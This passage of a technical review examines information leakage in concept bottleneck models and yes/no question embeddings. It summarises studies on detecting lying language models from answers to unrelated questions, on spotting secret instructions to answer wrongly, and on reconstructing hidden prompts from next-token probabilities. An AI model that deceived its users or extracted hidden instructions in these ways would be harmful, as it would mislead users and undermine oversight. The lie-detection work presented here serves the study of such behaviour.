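The hard values level off near 78%, while the soft ones keep rising towards the 99% that a similar network reached from the pixels. The hard values are also a warning, because they show that answers can help prediction even when none of the questions is meaningful.

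The way the researchers sampled the planes probably raised the accuracies. They gave every pixel a weight between 0 and 1, so each concept depended on whether a weighted total of ink was below some threshold. In this selection, the even digits, 0 and 6, usually take more ink than 1 and 7. The randomly generated concepts were therefore related to the label, and the accuracies might be lower for a task in which ink mattered less.

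All these experiments used small networks on simple data. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reported the same effect with uninformative and even empty concepts, and later work found it in much larger image models.

### Joint training rewards a code

Joint training rewards the answerer for encoding the label, but sequential training does not. Havasi and colleagues describe an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true answers can't distinguish them. But the answerer can learn to give fur a slightly higher probability than tail for cats, and the reverse for dogs, and the head can compare the two probabilities to tell the animals apart.

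This code barely raises the concept loss. Suppose the answerer gives both concepts a probability of 0.98 for every cat and dog. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which comes to 0.0404 for the two concepts together. Changing the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.97 raises the total to 0.0405. If the head multiplies the difference between the two logits by 5, it gives the right animal a probability of 0.996. The label loss falls from 0.693, the loss from guessing, to 0.004. The change would still reduce the overall loss if λ, the weight on the concept loss, were 1,000.

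Concept accuracy would not reveal the code, since all these probabilities round to the correct answer. An intervention could break the code. If a person confirms that a dog has fur and sets that probability to 1, the probability for fur rises above the one for tail, and the head predicts a cat.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested joint training with an incomplete question set. They drew three independent numbers and set the label to yes if at least two were positive. The concepts were whether each number was positive, but the model had only two outputs, trained on the first two concepts.

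A head given only the two true answers can reach at most 75% accuracy. Half the time the two answers agree and settle the label. The other half, the label depends on the missing answer and the head has to guess. Mahinpei and colleagues put the maximum at about 83%, but a network they trained on the two true answers reached exactly 75%. They also measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The true answers gave an AUC of 0.875, which is also the theoretical limit, while the jointly trained model reached 0.999.

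The other two outputs also carried information about the missing concept, the sign of the third number. Each predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75, where an output that represented only its own concept would have given 0.5. Even when the model had all three concepts, each output predicted the concepts it was not supposed to represent with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67. Adding a spare output without a label did not solve the problem, because that output didn't reliably capture the missing concept.

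*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) shows the same process in plots of the answerer's probabilities for one concept. The label was yes if either that concept or a second one was present. With separate training, the probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1, depending on the true answer. With joint training and λ at 1, they also split by the second concept and the label. With λ at 0.01, their distribution looked more like the label's than the concept's.

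In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) ran a test on real data, using the knee x-rays from Koh and colleagues. They trained models with only one of the ten findings at a time and compared them with a head that received the true value of that finding. The table gives the typical error (root mean square error) in the severity grade.

| Model | One finding (range over the ten) | All ten findings |
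|---|---|---|
| True findings | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

With joint training, a single number supposedly about one finding predicted nearly as well as ten such numbers. In every case, its error was 0.11 to 0.36 lower than the error from using the finding's true value. The x-ray findings are graded, and the answerer's output can fall between grades, so part of this advantage could be legitimate. But that can't explain the gap between joint and sequential training, because both use the same findings and the same kind of output.

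Margeloiu and colleagues describe sequential training as similar to using the true findings, but its error was slightly lower for nine of the ten findings and equal for the other. This would be expected if distance from the boundary leaks a little information, although the in-between grades could also explain it. In the right-hand column, which uses all ten findings, the true values gave far better results than any model's predictions, so the answerer's mistakes did much more harm than leakage could offset.

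More recent work confirms that joint training can make label predictions more accurate and concept predictions less accurate. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured how well a linear head could identify the species in CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, from the concept scores alone. In a model that computed each score from a small patch of the image, joint training raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

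### Evidence from the wrong part of the image

If an answer about a bird's wings depends on the whole bird, its probability can vary with features other than the wings. Margeloiu and colleagues tested for this dependence with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg color" did not highlight the leg under any of the three methods they tried. This happened with both independent and joint training, so the label was not the cause.

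This evidence was weak on its own because the researchers published maps for only a few photographs and acknowledged that existing saliency methods might be poorly suited to concept models. But later tests using other methods support it. In one, cited by Saralajew and colleagues, researchers compared where each concept responded most strongly with the marked position of the body part. Most concepts in standard models failed this test across eight image networks. In another test, masking part of the bird changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, whether or not the masked part was relevant to the concept.

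They also blurred body parts. In a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector as well as a probability, blurring the relevant part lowered the concept's probability by only 0.034 on average, and blurring a random area lowered it by about half as much. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

Soft answers can carry a lot of additional information. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the crowdworkers' notes for each photograph, and the best one identified the species 37.5% of the time. They then trained an answerer on the concepts alone, with no species loss, and a linear head identified the species from its scores 72% of the time. The notes are noisy, so 37.5% is a rough reference, not a strict limit. When the researchers restricted each score to a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, species accuracy dropped to 43%, and with 9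 by 9 patches it was 16%. Most of the information therefore seems to come from outside the patch, though smaller patches also made the concept predictions worse.

Rounding these scores didn't lower the result, as the unrestricted answerer's hard answers gave 72.6%, slightly more than its soft answers. On this benchmark, hard answers also carry unasked information, because the training labels assign the same attributes to every bird of a species. An answerer that recognises the species can output its whole attribute list, including attributes the photograph doesn't show, and that list identifies the species even when rounded to ones and zeros.

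With labels for individual photographs, rounding the soft scores lowered species accuracy. It fell from 57.2% to 52.1% for a jointly trained concept bottleneck model, and from 52.2% to 38.8% for the concept embedding model. Some of this loss could come from rounding away legitimate confidence about the concepts, so the differences do not measure leakage alone.

### When the answers reproduce the whole embedding

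With linear scores, *d* soft answers can reveal all the information in an embedding of *d* numbers. Suppose an image or text has an embedding **e**, and the logit for each question is a weighted sum of the numbers in **e**. (Any constant can move into the head's intercept.) The logits for *d* questions then form a vector **s** = W**e**, where each row of the matrix W holds the weights for one question. If no row is a weighted sum of the others, W has an inverse, and the head can recover the whole embedding as **e** = W⁻¹**s**.

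Any linear head on the embedding, with weights **u**, predicts **u**ᵀ**e** = (**u**ᵀW⁻¹)**s**, apart from the intercept. A linear head on the answers with weights **u**ᵀW⁻¹ therefore makes the same prediction for every input. With two dimensions, for example, the scores might be *e*₁ + *e*₂ and *e*₁ − *e*₂, and half their sum is *e*₁, even though neither score equals *e*₁.

The proof doesn't depend on what the questions mean, so it applies equally to careful questions and to random weights, as long as the rows are independent. Sigmoid probabilities contain the same information because one can convert them back to logits, although a linear head can't do the conversion. The proof doesn't cover hard answers because they are rounded, and rounding can't be reversed.

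Fewer questions still let part of the embedding through. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) proves a bound for *k* random linear scores when *k* is smaller than *d*. The head can use only the part of **u** in the *k* directions the scores measure. For random directions, that part contains on average *k*/*d* of the squared length of **u**, and the rest is lost. The expected squared error in reproducing the original prediction is therefore at most λ_max(1 − *k*/*d*)‖**u**‖², where λ_max is the embedding's largest variance in any direction. The bound falls linearly as questions are added and reaches zero at *k* = *d*.

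The distilled version of QA-Emb computes 674 answers from one internal representation. If that representation has 768 dimensions, as in the standard small RoBERTa, 674 random linear scores would lose on average only 12% of the squared length of **u**. The model's features are probabilities for real questions rather than random linear scores, so this figure is only a guide, but that many answers could still leak a lot of information that the questions didn't ask for.

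Joint training needs far fewer scores. If it can set the scores freely, one per class is enough, because each can be the score for a different class.

Experiments with meaningless concepts support the theory. Many recent concept models use CLIP, a network that places images and phrases in the same embedding space, and score a concept by the similarity between its phrase and the image. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) used random dictionary phrases as the concepts for CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten everyday categories. With 64 phrases and a 512-dimensional embedding, accuracy reached 90%, compared with about 95% for a linear head on the full embedding. In a comparison with 60 concepts, replacing the random phrases with phrases a language model wrote for the task raised accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.9%.

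The meaning of the concepts mattered more on a harder task with 200 bird species. Using 400 concepts, random phrases scored 52.2% and relevant ones 65.1%. A high score with random concepts therefore shows that leakage is possible, but it doesn't prove that a model with good concepts relies on it to the same extent.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call the underlying weakness the linearity problem. When the answerer and the head are both linear, the two steps multiply out to a single linear classifier on the embedding. Their linear models reached over 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of the image dataset ImageNet, whether the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. They propose adding a non-linear layer to the answerer so that the two steps no longer reduce to one. This can't be a complete solution, because the answerers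 in the experiments of Mahinpei and colleagues were non-linear and still leaked.

### Limiting the number of concepts

Srivastava and colleagues concluded from their proof that leakage grows with the number of scores the head can combine. They therefore proposed comparing models at a fixed number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. They suggested an NEC of five, which is few enough for a person to check.

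Their own model, VLG-CBM, gets its training labels from an object detector, which looks for each concept in the image. They compared it with a layer of random, untrained scores, again allowing about five per class:

| Dataset | Embedding | Random scores | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.0% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet | Network trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 73.2% |
| Birds | CLIP | 25.4% | 60.4% |
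| Birds | Network trained on the birds | 68.9% | 75.8% |

The limit hurts random scores much more than meaningful ones in the first three rows, but the two differ little in the last row. The embedding in that row came from a network that had already learned to tell the bird species apart. The head could also choose the five most useful of 512 random scores for each class, so most of the species information still got through.

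Labels can also leak class information when the number of concepts per prediction is limited. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out that VLG-CBM assigns each concept to particular classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. A concept that is positive for only one species is almost the same as a label for that species. When they replaced the bird concepts with random words and kept the labelling procedure, the model came close to the accuracy of an unrestricted network, about 77%, using only one or two concepts per prediction.

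When De Santis and colleagues had the detector check every concept in every image, accuracy fell substantially for both real concepts and random words. Real concepts then did slightly better than random words when the model could use only a few concepts per prediction. With ten or more, random words did as well as real concepts, even in the researchers' own model.

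## What language-model answers reveal beyond the question

In most of the experiments above, researchers trained the answerer on the concepts, and sometimes on the label too. A language model that answers yes/no questions about a text usually gets no such training, and only the head learns from the label. This removes one source of leakage, in which joint training rewards the answerer for encoding label information in its soft answers. The other source remains, because a language model's soft answer also depends on a distance from a boundary.

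### From hidden state to soft answer

A language model processes its prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a hidden state, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers from which it predicts the next token. When the prompt contains a text, a question and an instruction to reply yes or no, the hidden state for the last token depends on all three.

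*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes the final step from hidden state to prediction. The model has a fixed weight vector for every token in its vocabulary, and scores each token by taking the dot product of its vector with the hidden state **h**. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to give probabilities. The soft answer is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The softmax total cancels out, leaving sigmoid((**w**_yes − **w**_no)·**h**).

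The logit is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, as in a linear image classifier. Anything in the text that moves the hidden state in the direction of **w**_yes − **w**_no changes the soft answer, even if the question doesn't ask about it.

For example, suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, one for evidence of dialogue and one for colloquial tone, and the difference between the weight vectors were (3, 2.5). A description of the weather with the hidden state (−1.3, 0) would get a logit of −3.9 and a probability of 0.02. A grumbling sentence with the hidden state (−1.3, 1) would get a logit of −1.4 and a probability of 0.20. The hard answer to "Does the sentence include dialogue?" is no for both, and the evidence of dialogue is the same, so the difference in probability comes entirely from tone. The weight on tone may even help the answerer, if colloquial sentences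 contain dialogue more often. The numbers in real hidden states aren't labeled like this, but the arithmetic is the same.

The linear scores in the previous section were many weighted sums of a single embedding, so enough of them could reveal all of it. A language model also uses the same weights for every question, but its hidden state changes because the question is part of the prompt. No theorem guarantees that a few thousand such answers reveal the text.

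The answers may still have much in common. Most current language models work from left to right, so if the text comes before the question, the model processes the text first. It can store the results and reuse them for every question, which Benara and colleagues mention as a way to reduce the computation QA-Emb needs. All the answers then draw on the same internal vectors for the text.

The label never changes a frozen answerer's weights, but it can still affect which answers the head receives. QA-Emb's elastic net keeps the questions whose answers help to predict the brain responses. With soft answers, this kind of selection could favour a question because its answer's probability happens to correlate with something the question doesn't ask about. A frozen model might also have been trained on a public benchmark's labels.

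### Recovering the prompt from probabilities

Research on hidden prompts shows how much of a text survives in the final hidden state. Companies often put instructions before a user's message without showing them to the user, and researchers have tested whether the model's output reveals those instructions. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct a prompt from the model's probabilities for just the next token.

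In a small initial test, researchers took 100 Wikipedia texts, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. One measure of the difference, which gives most weight to likely tokens, could fall to zero as the distance from the changed word grew. But when they compared the probabilities bit by bit, at 16-bit precision, differences remained. The choice of synonym still affected the probabilities of unlikely tokens, even though it hardly changed the prediction.

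In the main experiment, a second language model with 222 million parameters learned to turn probabilities back into prompts, using 2.33 million instructions. Given all 32,000 next-token probabilities from Llama-2 7B, it recovered 27% of unseen prompts exactly, and 23% for the chat version. A similar model given text sampled from the chat version, instead of probabilities, recovered none exactly.

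Many of the failed reconstructions were close to the original. One kept the structure of a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize but asked about *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. The exact wording was harder to recover for unfamiliar kinds of prompt, with success rates of 6% to 11% on two other collections.

Nazir and colleagues explain why so much information is available. The difference between the log-probabilities of two tokens is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so one can recover the hidden state, up to a linear transformation, from as many independent differences as it has numbers. Most of the 32,000 probabilities are therefore redundant. When they used only this compressed form for a single token, they recovered 24% of the chat model's prompts exactly, about the same as before. They recovered 51% when they used the probabilities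 at 64 successive steps of the model's reply.

Some prompts can be recovered without probabilities if the reply is long enough. In the same comparison, an earlier method that uses only generated text recovered 21% of the prompts. *PTP* (2026) also works from the text of replies, using an inverse model trained first on reversed text and then on pairs of prompts and replies. It aims to find a prompt that would produce the observed reply, not necessarily the original prompt.

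A question-answer feature contains much less information than a hidden state or a full next-token distribution. The yes/no logit is just one of the log-probability differences that Nazir and colleagues use, and Llama-2 7B's hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Morris and colleagues found that reconstruction was generally poor until they included almost the entire distribution. A single answer stored at 16-bit precision can take at most 65,536 values, so it can't identify a text among millions, although several hundred answers could in principle.

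A head may not be able to use that information. The inversion models are large networks trained on millions of examples, while QA-Emb's head is a linear regression trained on far less data. Prompt recovery shows that the hidden state retains details that the next token doesn't need, but not how many of them lie along the direction that separates "yes" from "no", or how easily a simple head could extract them.

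### Detecting lies with unrelated questions

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, used a logistic regression to predict whether a model had lied from its yes/no answers to 48 fixed questions. They define a lie as a wrong answer to a question that the model gets right under normal prompting. After the model had given an answer that might be a lie, they asked it each of the 48 questions separately, resetting the conversation in between.

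Of the 48 questions, 24 were about lying, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?". Ten were factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 were ambiguous or meaningless, including one in an invented language and one that told the model to pick randomly between yes and no. Asking "Did you just lie?" didn't help, because GPT-3.5 never answered that it had.

Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the detector on 70% of a set of 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers from GPT-3.5, then applied it unchanged to other kinds of lies and other models. They compared hard yes-or-no answers with the logit, the difference between the log-probabilities of yes and no. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) for the ambiguous questions alone.

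| Test | Hard answers | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same kind | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Lies about one topic only | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Lies told to achieve a goal, such as a sale | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Other models, prompted to lie | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Other models, fine-tuned to lie | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Noise reduction is a poor explanation for these results. When a model is told to pick randomly, there is no correct answer for the logits to estimate more accurately, let alone one that depends on whether the previous statement was a lie. Yet the logits separated topic-specific lies from honest answers almost perfectly. This is the closest parallel in language models to the experiment in which soft answers about absent 4s and 5s helped classify other digits.

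Across all three groups of questions and ten tests, logits did better in 19 of 30 comparisons, hard answers did better in three, and the rest were ties. The gap was largest for topic-specific lies, where hard answers scored 0.55. The detector had learned its weights from a different kind of lie and may have failed to transfer, so this score doesn't show that rounding destroyed all the information. On new examples of the kind of lie it had learned from, hard answers to the ambiguous questions reached 0.98, which shows that hard answers can also carry information the questions didn't ask for.

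The signal seems to be a tendency to keep lying. The detector's output correlated strongly (between 0.84 and 0.96) with how often the model lied in later replies. When the researchers inserted wrong answers as an honest model's replies, the detector still gave a low probability of lying, so it was not simply responding to false statements. It also worked on models fine-tuned to lie, which had no instruction to lie in their prompts. Pacchiardi and colleagues give this result in reply to the possible objection that the detector picks up traces of that instruction, which was in the prompt of most of the lying models.

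That tendency also limits how far the experiment's results apply to ordinary question sets. The model answering the questions was also the one lying, and a readiness to lie can change how a model answers almost anything. When a model answers questions about someone else's sentence, the sentence's tone or topic may affect unrelated answers much less. Half of the 48 questions were also about lying, so only part of the information in their answers goes beyond what was asked.

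### Follow-up questions as features

Soft answers can also predict whether a language model has made a mistake. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, had a model answer a question, then asked it roughly 50 follow-up questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are your responses free from bias?". GPT-4 wrote 40 of them. A linear classifier used the model's probability of answering yes to each follow-up question to predict whether the original answer was right. The classifier also used the model's confidence before and after answering and, on tasks with fixed options, the probabilities of those options.

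The researchers compared these features with two much larger ones, the model's hidden state at the last token and its probabilities for the entire vocabulary. These are AUCs for LLaMA3-8B on five of their benchmarks.

| Benchmark | One confidence question | Follow-up features | Hidden state | All token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
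| Natural Questions (search queries) | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| DHate (hate speech) | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The follow-up features did better than the hidden state on the first three benchmarks and worse on the last two. Soft answers are therefore more than a partial copy of one hidden state. Each question makes the model compute something more about its answer, and 50 features are easier to fit than thousands. On hate speech, however, the hidden state contained much relevant information that was missing from the answers.

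High accuracy alone doesn't show leakage in this experiment. The true answer to "Is your answer correct?" is the label itself, so a less noisy reply to that question alone would improve the prediction. Sam and colleagues ran a control that tests for leakage better. They replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated pieces of text and recorded the probability of yes after each one. The questions generally worked better, but the unrelated text still produced useful features for LLaMA3-8B on all three benchmarks tested. Asking GPT-4 for a more varied set of questions did not reliably help. The meaning of a prompt therefore explains only part of its value as a feature, much as with the random concepts for images.

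The features could also reveal properties of the model that no question mentioned. A linear classifier could tell whether LLaMA3-8B stored its weights at 16 or 32 bits with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.54 for the confidence question. The change in precision should rarely turn a yes into a no, so much of this signal is presumably in digits that rounding would remove. The features also showed with 93% accuracy whether GPT-4o-mini had secret instructions to answer BoolQ questions incorrectly.

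Some changes in context leave no such trace. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to be "a helpful and cautious assistant", a linear classifier could tell the resulting features from the originals only 54% of the time, close to guessing. Although a hidden state can depend on the whole prompt, some parts of the prompt may have no detectable effect on the answers.

Sam and colleagues also replaced each of GPT-3.5's probabilities with the average of several sampled answers, which lowered AUC by less than two points on one benchmark. This shows that hiding the probabilities from users wouldn't prevent leakage if they can ask the same question repeatedly. It doesn't test rounding, because the average of ten yes/no samples can take eleven values and is itself a soft answer.

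### When an answer follows a different quality

An answerer can also respond to the wrong property of a text. The language models that mistook other quantitative texts for mathematics research, for example, were apparently responding to numbers and notation. Such errors can reveal information the question didn't ask for, even in hard yes-or-no answers, because a wrong yes indicates that the text is quantitative.

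Published examples of question-answer embeddings contain similar cases. Oda and colleagues show their model's answers for the search query "what level is blood pressure too low". The model answered yes to whether the text was likely to be used in academic settings or coursework, and to whether it had a clear intent to explain a concept or process. The query doesn't explain anything, so the model may have associated medical subjects with teaching and explanation.

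Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) give an example in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* that uses the titles of two studies, one on cocoa and one on dark chocolate. Asked whether the method discussed was "aligned with scientific standards", their model answered yes for both. A title can't establish that, but it does show that the text comes from a research paper. A head that gave this feature a positive weight might be using it to detect academic writing, while a reader would take the feature for a judgement of quality.

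These are single examples, so they don't show how common the problem is. In both systems, a smaller model had learned to imitate a language model's answers, and the imitation may have caused the mistake.

Language-model judges could make the same kind of error. A judge asked to rate accuracy might give higher scores to fluent writing. Stronger evidence of this would be a drop in the accuracy score when the style is made clumsier but the facts stay the same. A correlation between accuracy and fluency scores wouldn't prove it, because careful writers tend to be both accurate and fluent.

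### One encoder for 674 answers

The distilled version of QA-Emb is closer to the image classifiers than to a language model that reads each question. It computes every answer from the same 768-number RoBERTa-base representation of the snippet, without using the wording of the questions.

How closely the linear-score argument applies depends on the layers between the representation and the answers. Benara and colleagues call these layers "classification heads" but don't describe their structure. Hugging Face's standard RoBERTa classifier has one hidden layer of 768 units, then computes a separate weighted sum of those units for each output. With that design, the 674 logits would be linear scores of the same 768 numbers. If none of the scores were redundant, the logits would determine all but 94 dimensions of the hidden layer. If each question had its own hidden layer, the logits would still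 depend on one shared vector, but a linear head couldn't simply undo the calculation.

Even with the standard design, some of that information would be hard for a regression to use. Many of QA-Emb's questions overlap, so their scores are probably similar. Suppose two shared dimensions are *e*₁ and *e*₂, and the logits for two near-identical questions are *e*₁ and *e*₁ + 0.05*e*₂. The regression can recover *e*₂ by subtracting the first logit from the second and multiplying the difference by 20. But ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which would be 800 here, compared with 1 for using *e*₁ directly. It would therefore tend to make little use of *e*₂ unless doing so improved the prediction considerably.

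The regression also received probabilities, which a linear head can't convert back to logits. Benara and colleagues fine-tuned all of RoBERTa to reproduce the answers, which may have removed some details irrelevant to the questions, although the training didn't require this.

The average gain from soft answers was only 0.002, but this is weak evidence against leakage because the brain data left little room for improvement. BERT, which has the same width as RoBERTa-base, predicted the data no better than the distilled model's hard answers, and the best LLaMA embedding was less than 0.01 above the original QA-Emb. Soft answers could leak most of RoBERTa's representation and still barely improve predictions of brain activity, unless the representation held predictive information that the hard answers lacked.

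There was also little room for noise reduction. Each prediction combines answers to many questions about many overlapping snippets, so individual mistakes already tend to cancel out, as Benara and colleagues point out. A small gain would be expected under either explanation. The shared encoder makes leakage possible, but this benchmark is poorly suited to detecting it.

### Newer question sets keep hard answers

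Sun and colleagues built a larger system of this type, called CQG-MBQA, for general use. They sorted 6.8 million texts into 5,000 clusters and had GPT-4o-mini write questions that should get a yes for texts in one cluster and a no for texts elsewhere. After removing weak questions and near-duplicates, they had 9,614 questions. GPT-4o-mini answered each question for about 1,000 texts, and the researchers trained a small network per question to reproduce those answers using text embeddings from an existing model, UAE-Large-V1, which they kept frozen.

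The features are hard answers, normally with a threshold of 0.5. Sun and colleagues varied the threshold and the number of questions but kept the answers binary. Their measure of interpretability, "cognitive load", depends on binary answers because it counts the questions answered yes for both texts, which a person reads to explain why the texts are similar. It averaged 449 for their questions and 1,467 for a set written with QA-Emb's method. With soft answers, every question would contribute something to the similarity, so there would be no separate list of shared yes answers to count.

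Both question sets used the same frozen embedding, so one can compare each with the embedding itself. The scores below are averages over several datasets, and a perfect score is 100.

| Representation | Text similarity | Retrieval | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-Large-V1 embedding | 85.9 | 60.0 | 42.1 |
| Hard answers, Sun and colleagues' questions | 77.6 | 30.3 | 35.5 |
| Hard answers, QA-Emb-style questions | 65.2 | 17.0 | 29.0 |

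The choice of questions made a large difference, even though the second set was slightly bigger, with 10,654 questions. If the answers only re-encoded the embedding, the two sets would probably perform more alike. The hard answers also scored only half as high as the embedding on retrieval.

Soft answers would probably recover some of that loss, but the improvement would be difficult to interpret. The embedding has 1,024 numbers, and the system computes more than nine times as many answers. If the small networks were linear, 1,024 independent logits would be enough to reconstruct the embedding exactly. They are not linear, so a simple head might recover less. Even so, better retrieval with soft answers could easily come from leaked information about the original embedding.

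The small networks' answers are also noisy. They matched GPT-4o-mini's answers 96% of the time, but most answers were no. When the networks predicted yes, GPT-4o-mini's answer was also yes in only 74% of cases. One reason is that training weighted yes answers about 7.5 times as heavily as no answers, which also pushes the probabilities upwards. The raw probabilities would therefore need recalibration before anyone could read them as confidence.

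Oda and colleagues use a similar method, also with binary features, and arrange their questions in levels from general to specific. They argue that people may disagree about what an embedding means when all its dimensions take graded values, and that sparse yes/no answers leave less room for disagreement.

Oda and colleagues found that a threshold near 0.3 worked best, which suggests that a cut at one half discards something useful. Texts with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.5 were apparently more useful when counted as yes than as no. Some of those answers may have been correct yeses with low probabilities, while others may have reflected a related topic. Oda and colleagues warn that a very low threshold may produce a yes where a person would answer no.

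## The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defends one kind of leakage, which it calls benign, while most research on concept bottleneck models treats leakage as a defect to remove. Real question sets are usually incomplete, so a model that relies only on the true answers loses accuracy. Leakage can supply the information that the questions miss, and in a suitably trained model a person can still improve the predictions by correcting the answers.

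### What a strict bottleneck costs

Suppose a model has to recognise reptiles, but none of its questions is about scales. The missing information is I(Y;X|C), the information that the input X still provides about the label Y once the true answers C are known. A complete question set would make it zero, but question sets are rarely complete because annotation is expensive and it is hard to list in advance every property that a later task will need. Having a language model write the concepts doesn't solve the problem. Models built that way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and they can only use properties that people can name.

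When Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird classifiers on fewer and fewer concepts, the models that restrict leakage lost the most accuracy.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a similar drop in performance for a language model. The model's hidden state is the sum of a part built from known concepts, a part built from unknown ones, and a residual that holds whatever the other two fail to capture. Without the residual, the model was worse at predicting text from the start of training. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, and the developers kept the residual.

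The argument assumes that users won't accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga states this assumption and cites user studies to support it. Another option is to write the missing questions, which can also improve the existing concepts. In a text classification task in *Concept frustration* (2026), leaving out the concept of sentiment intensity distorted how the model represented positive and negative sentiment, and adding it reduced the distortion. A residual could supply the missing information without correcting the distorted concepts.

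### Two conditions for benign leakage

The definition splits the model's information into the answers, which change when a person intervenes, and a residual, R, which interventions do not change. The split is clearest in a hybrid model, whose head receives the concept probabilities along with some extra unlabelled numbers.

Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residual holds all the information about the label that the true answers miss.
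- **Localisation:** given everything else in the model, the part that an intervention changes tells as much about the label as the true answer does, given the other true answers.

For example, suppose four equally common bird species each have a different combination of two properties, a crest and a hooked bill. Identifying the species takes two bits. If the only question asked is whether the bird has a crest, and the answer is always correct, it provides one bit and the other is missing.

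| What the residual holds | Sufficiency | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fails | Holds |
| Bill shape | Holds | Holds |
| Bill shape and crest | Holds | Fails |

In the last row, the head can get information about the crest from the residual without using the answer. Correcting the answer might then have no effect on the prediction, even though the model is accurate and its answers are right.

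### Training on corrected answers

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. For each training example, the model replaces all its predicted answers with the true ones, leaves the residual unchanged, and predicts the label again. The new term is the error of this second prediction, multiplied by a weight, λ_int. Computing it takes only one more pass through the head, and in one test on a concept embedding model it added about 10% to training time.

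This full-intervention loss promotes sufficiency. If the head is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is the uncertainty about the label that remains given C and R:

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

The first term on the right depends only on the question set. Training can therefore reduce the loss only by increasing the second term, the information in the residual that the answers lack. That term can't exceed I(Y;X|C), because the model computes the residual from the input. The derivation assumes that interventions replace the answers and leave the residual unchanged.

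Localisation is harder to guarantee, since estimating the mutual information is likely to be intractable when the representations are large. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation emerges anyway, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If training always supplies the true answer about the crest in the same place, it is simpler for the network to read it there than to encode it again in the residual.

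In an experiment that supports this, Espinosa Zarlenga assigned 22 internal units of an ordinary network to 22 bird concepts and overwrote those units with the true answers when computing the new loss. Nothing else in the training linked the units to the concepts. The units still came to predict their concepts with a mean AUC of 80.79%, and interventions on them improved the species predictions. Models trained directly on the same concepts reach about 94%, so the loss encourages localisation but is a poor substitute for direct training.

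### The experiment with 22 bird concepts

The main test used the bird photographs with the 112 species-level attributes from Koh and colleagues. These form 28 groups, such as wing colour and size. To make the set incomplete, Espinosa Zarlenga kept seven randomly chosen groups, which left 22 concepts for identifying 200 species.

The leaky model was a hybrid that used 500 unlabelled numbers alongside its 22 concept probabilities and was trained with the full-intervention loss. The comparison model was trained independently, so its head learned from true answers and had little opportunity to exploit leakage.

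| | Leaky hybrid | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Mean AUC for the concepts | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The hybrid was 26 points more accurate at identifying birds, although its concept predictions were no better, so almost all of the gain must come from information outside the 22 concepts. Interventions also worked. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent model was when given all 22 true answers, so it was still using the leaked information.

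Without the loss, interventions on this incomplete set produced almost no improvement in the large hybrid or in a joint model that used logits. With all 112 concepts, the same kinds of model responded to interventions, though less than the independent model. An incomplete question set therefore seems to make leakage more harmful, as well as more tempting to allow.

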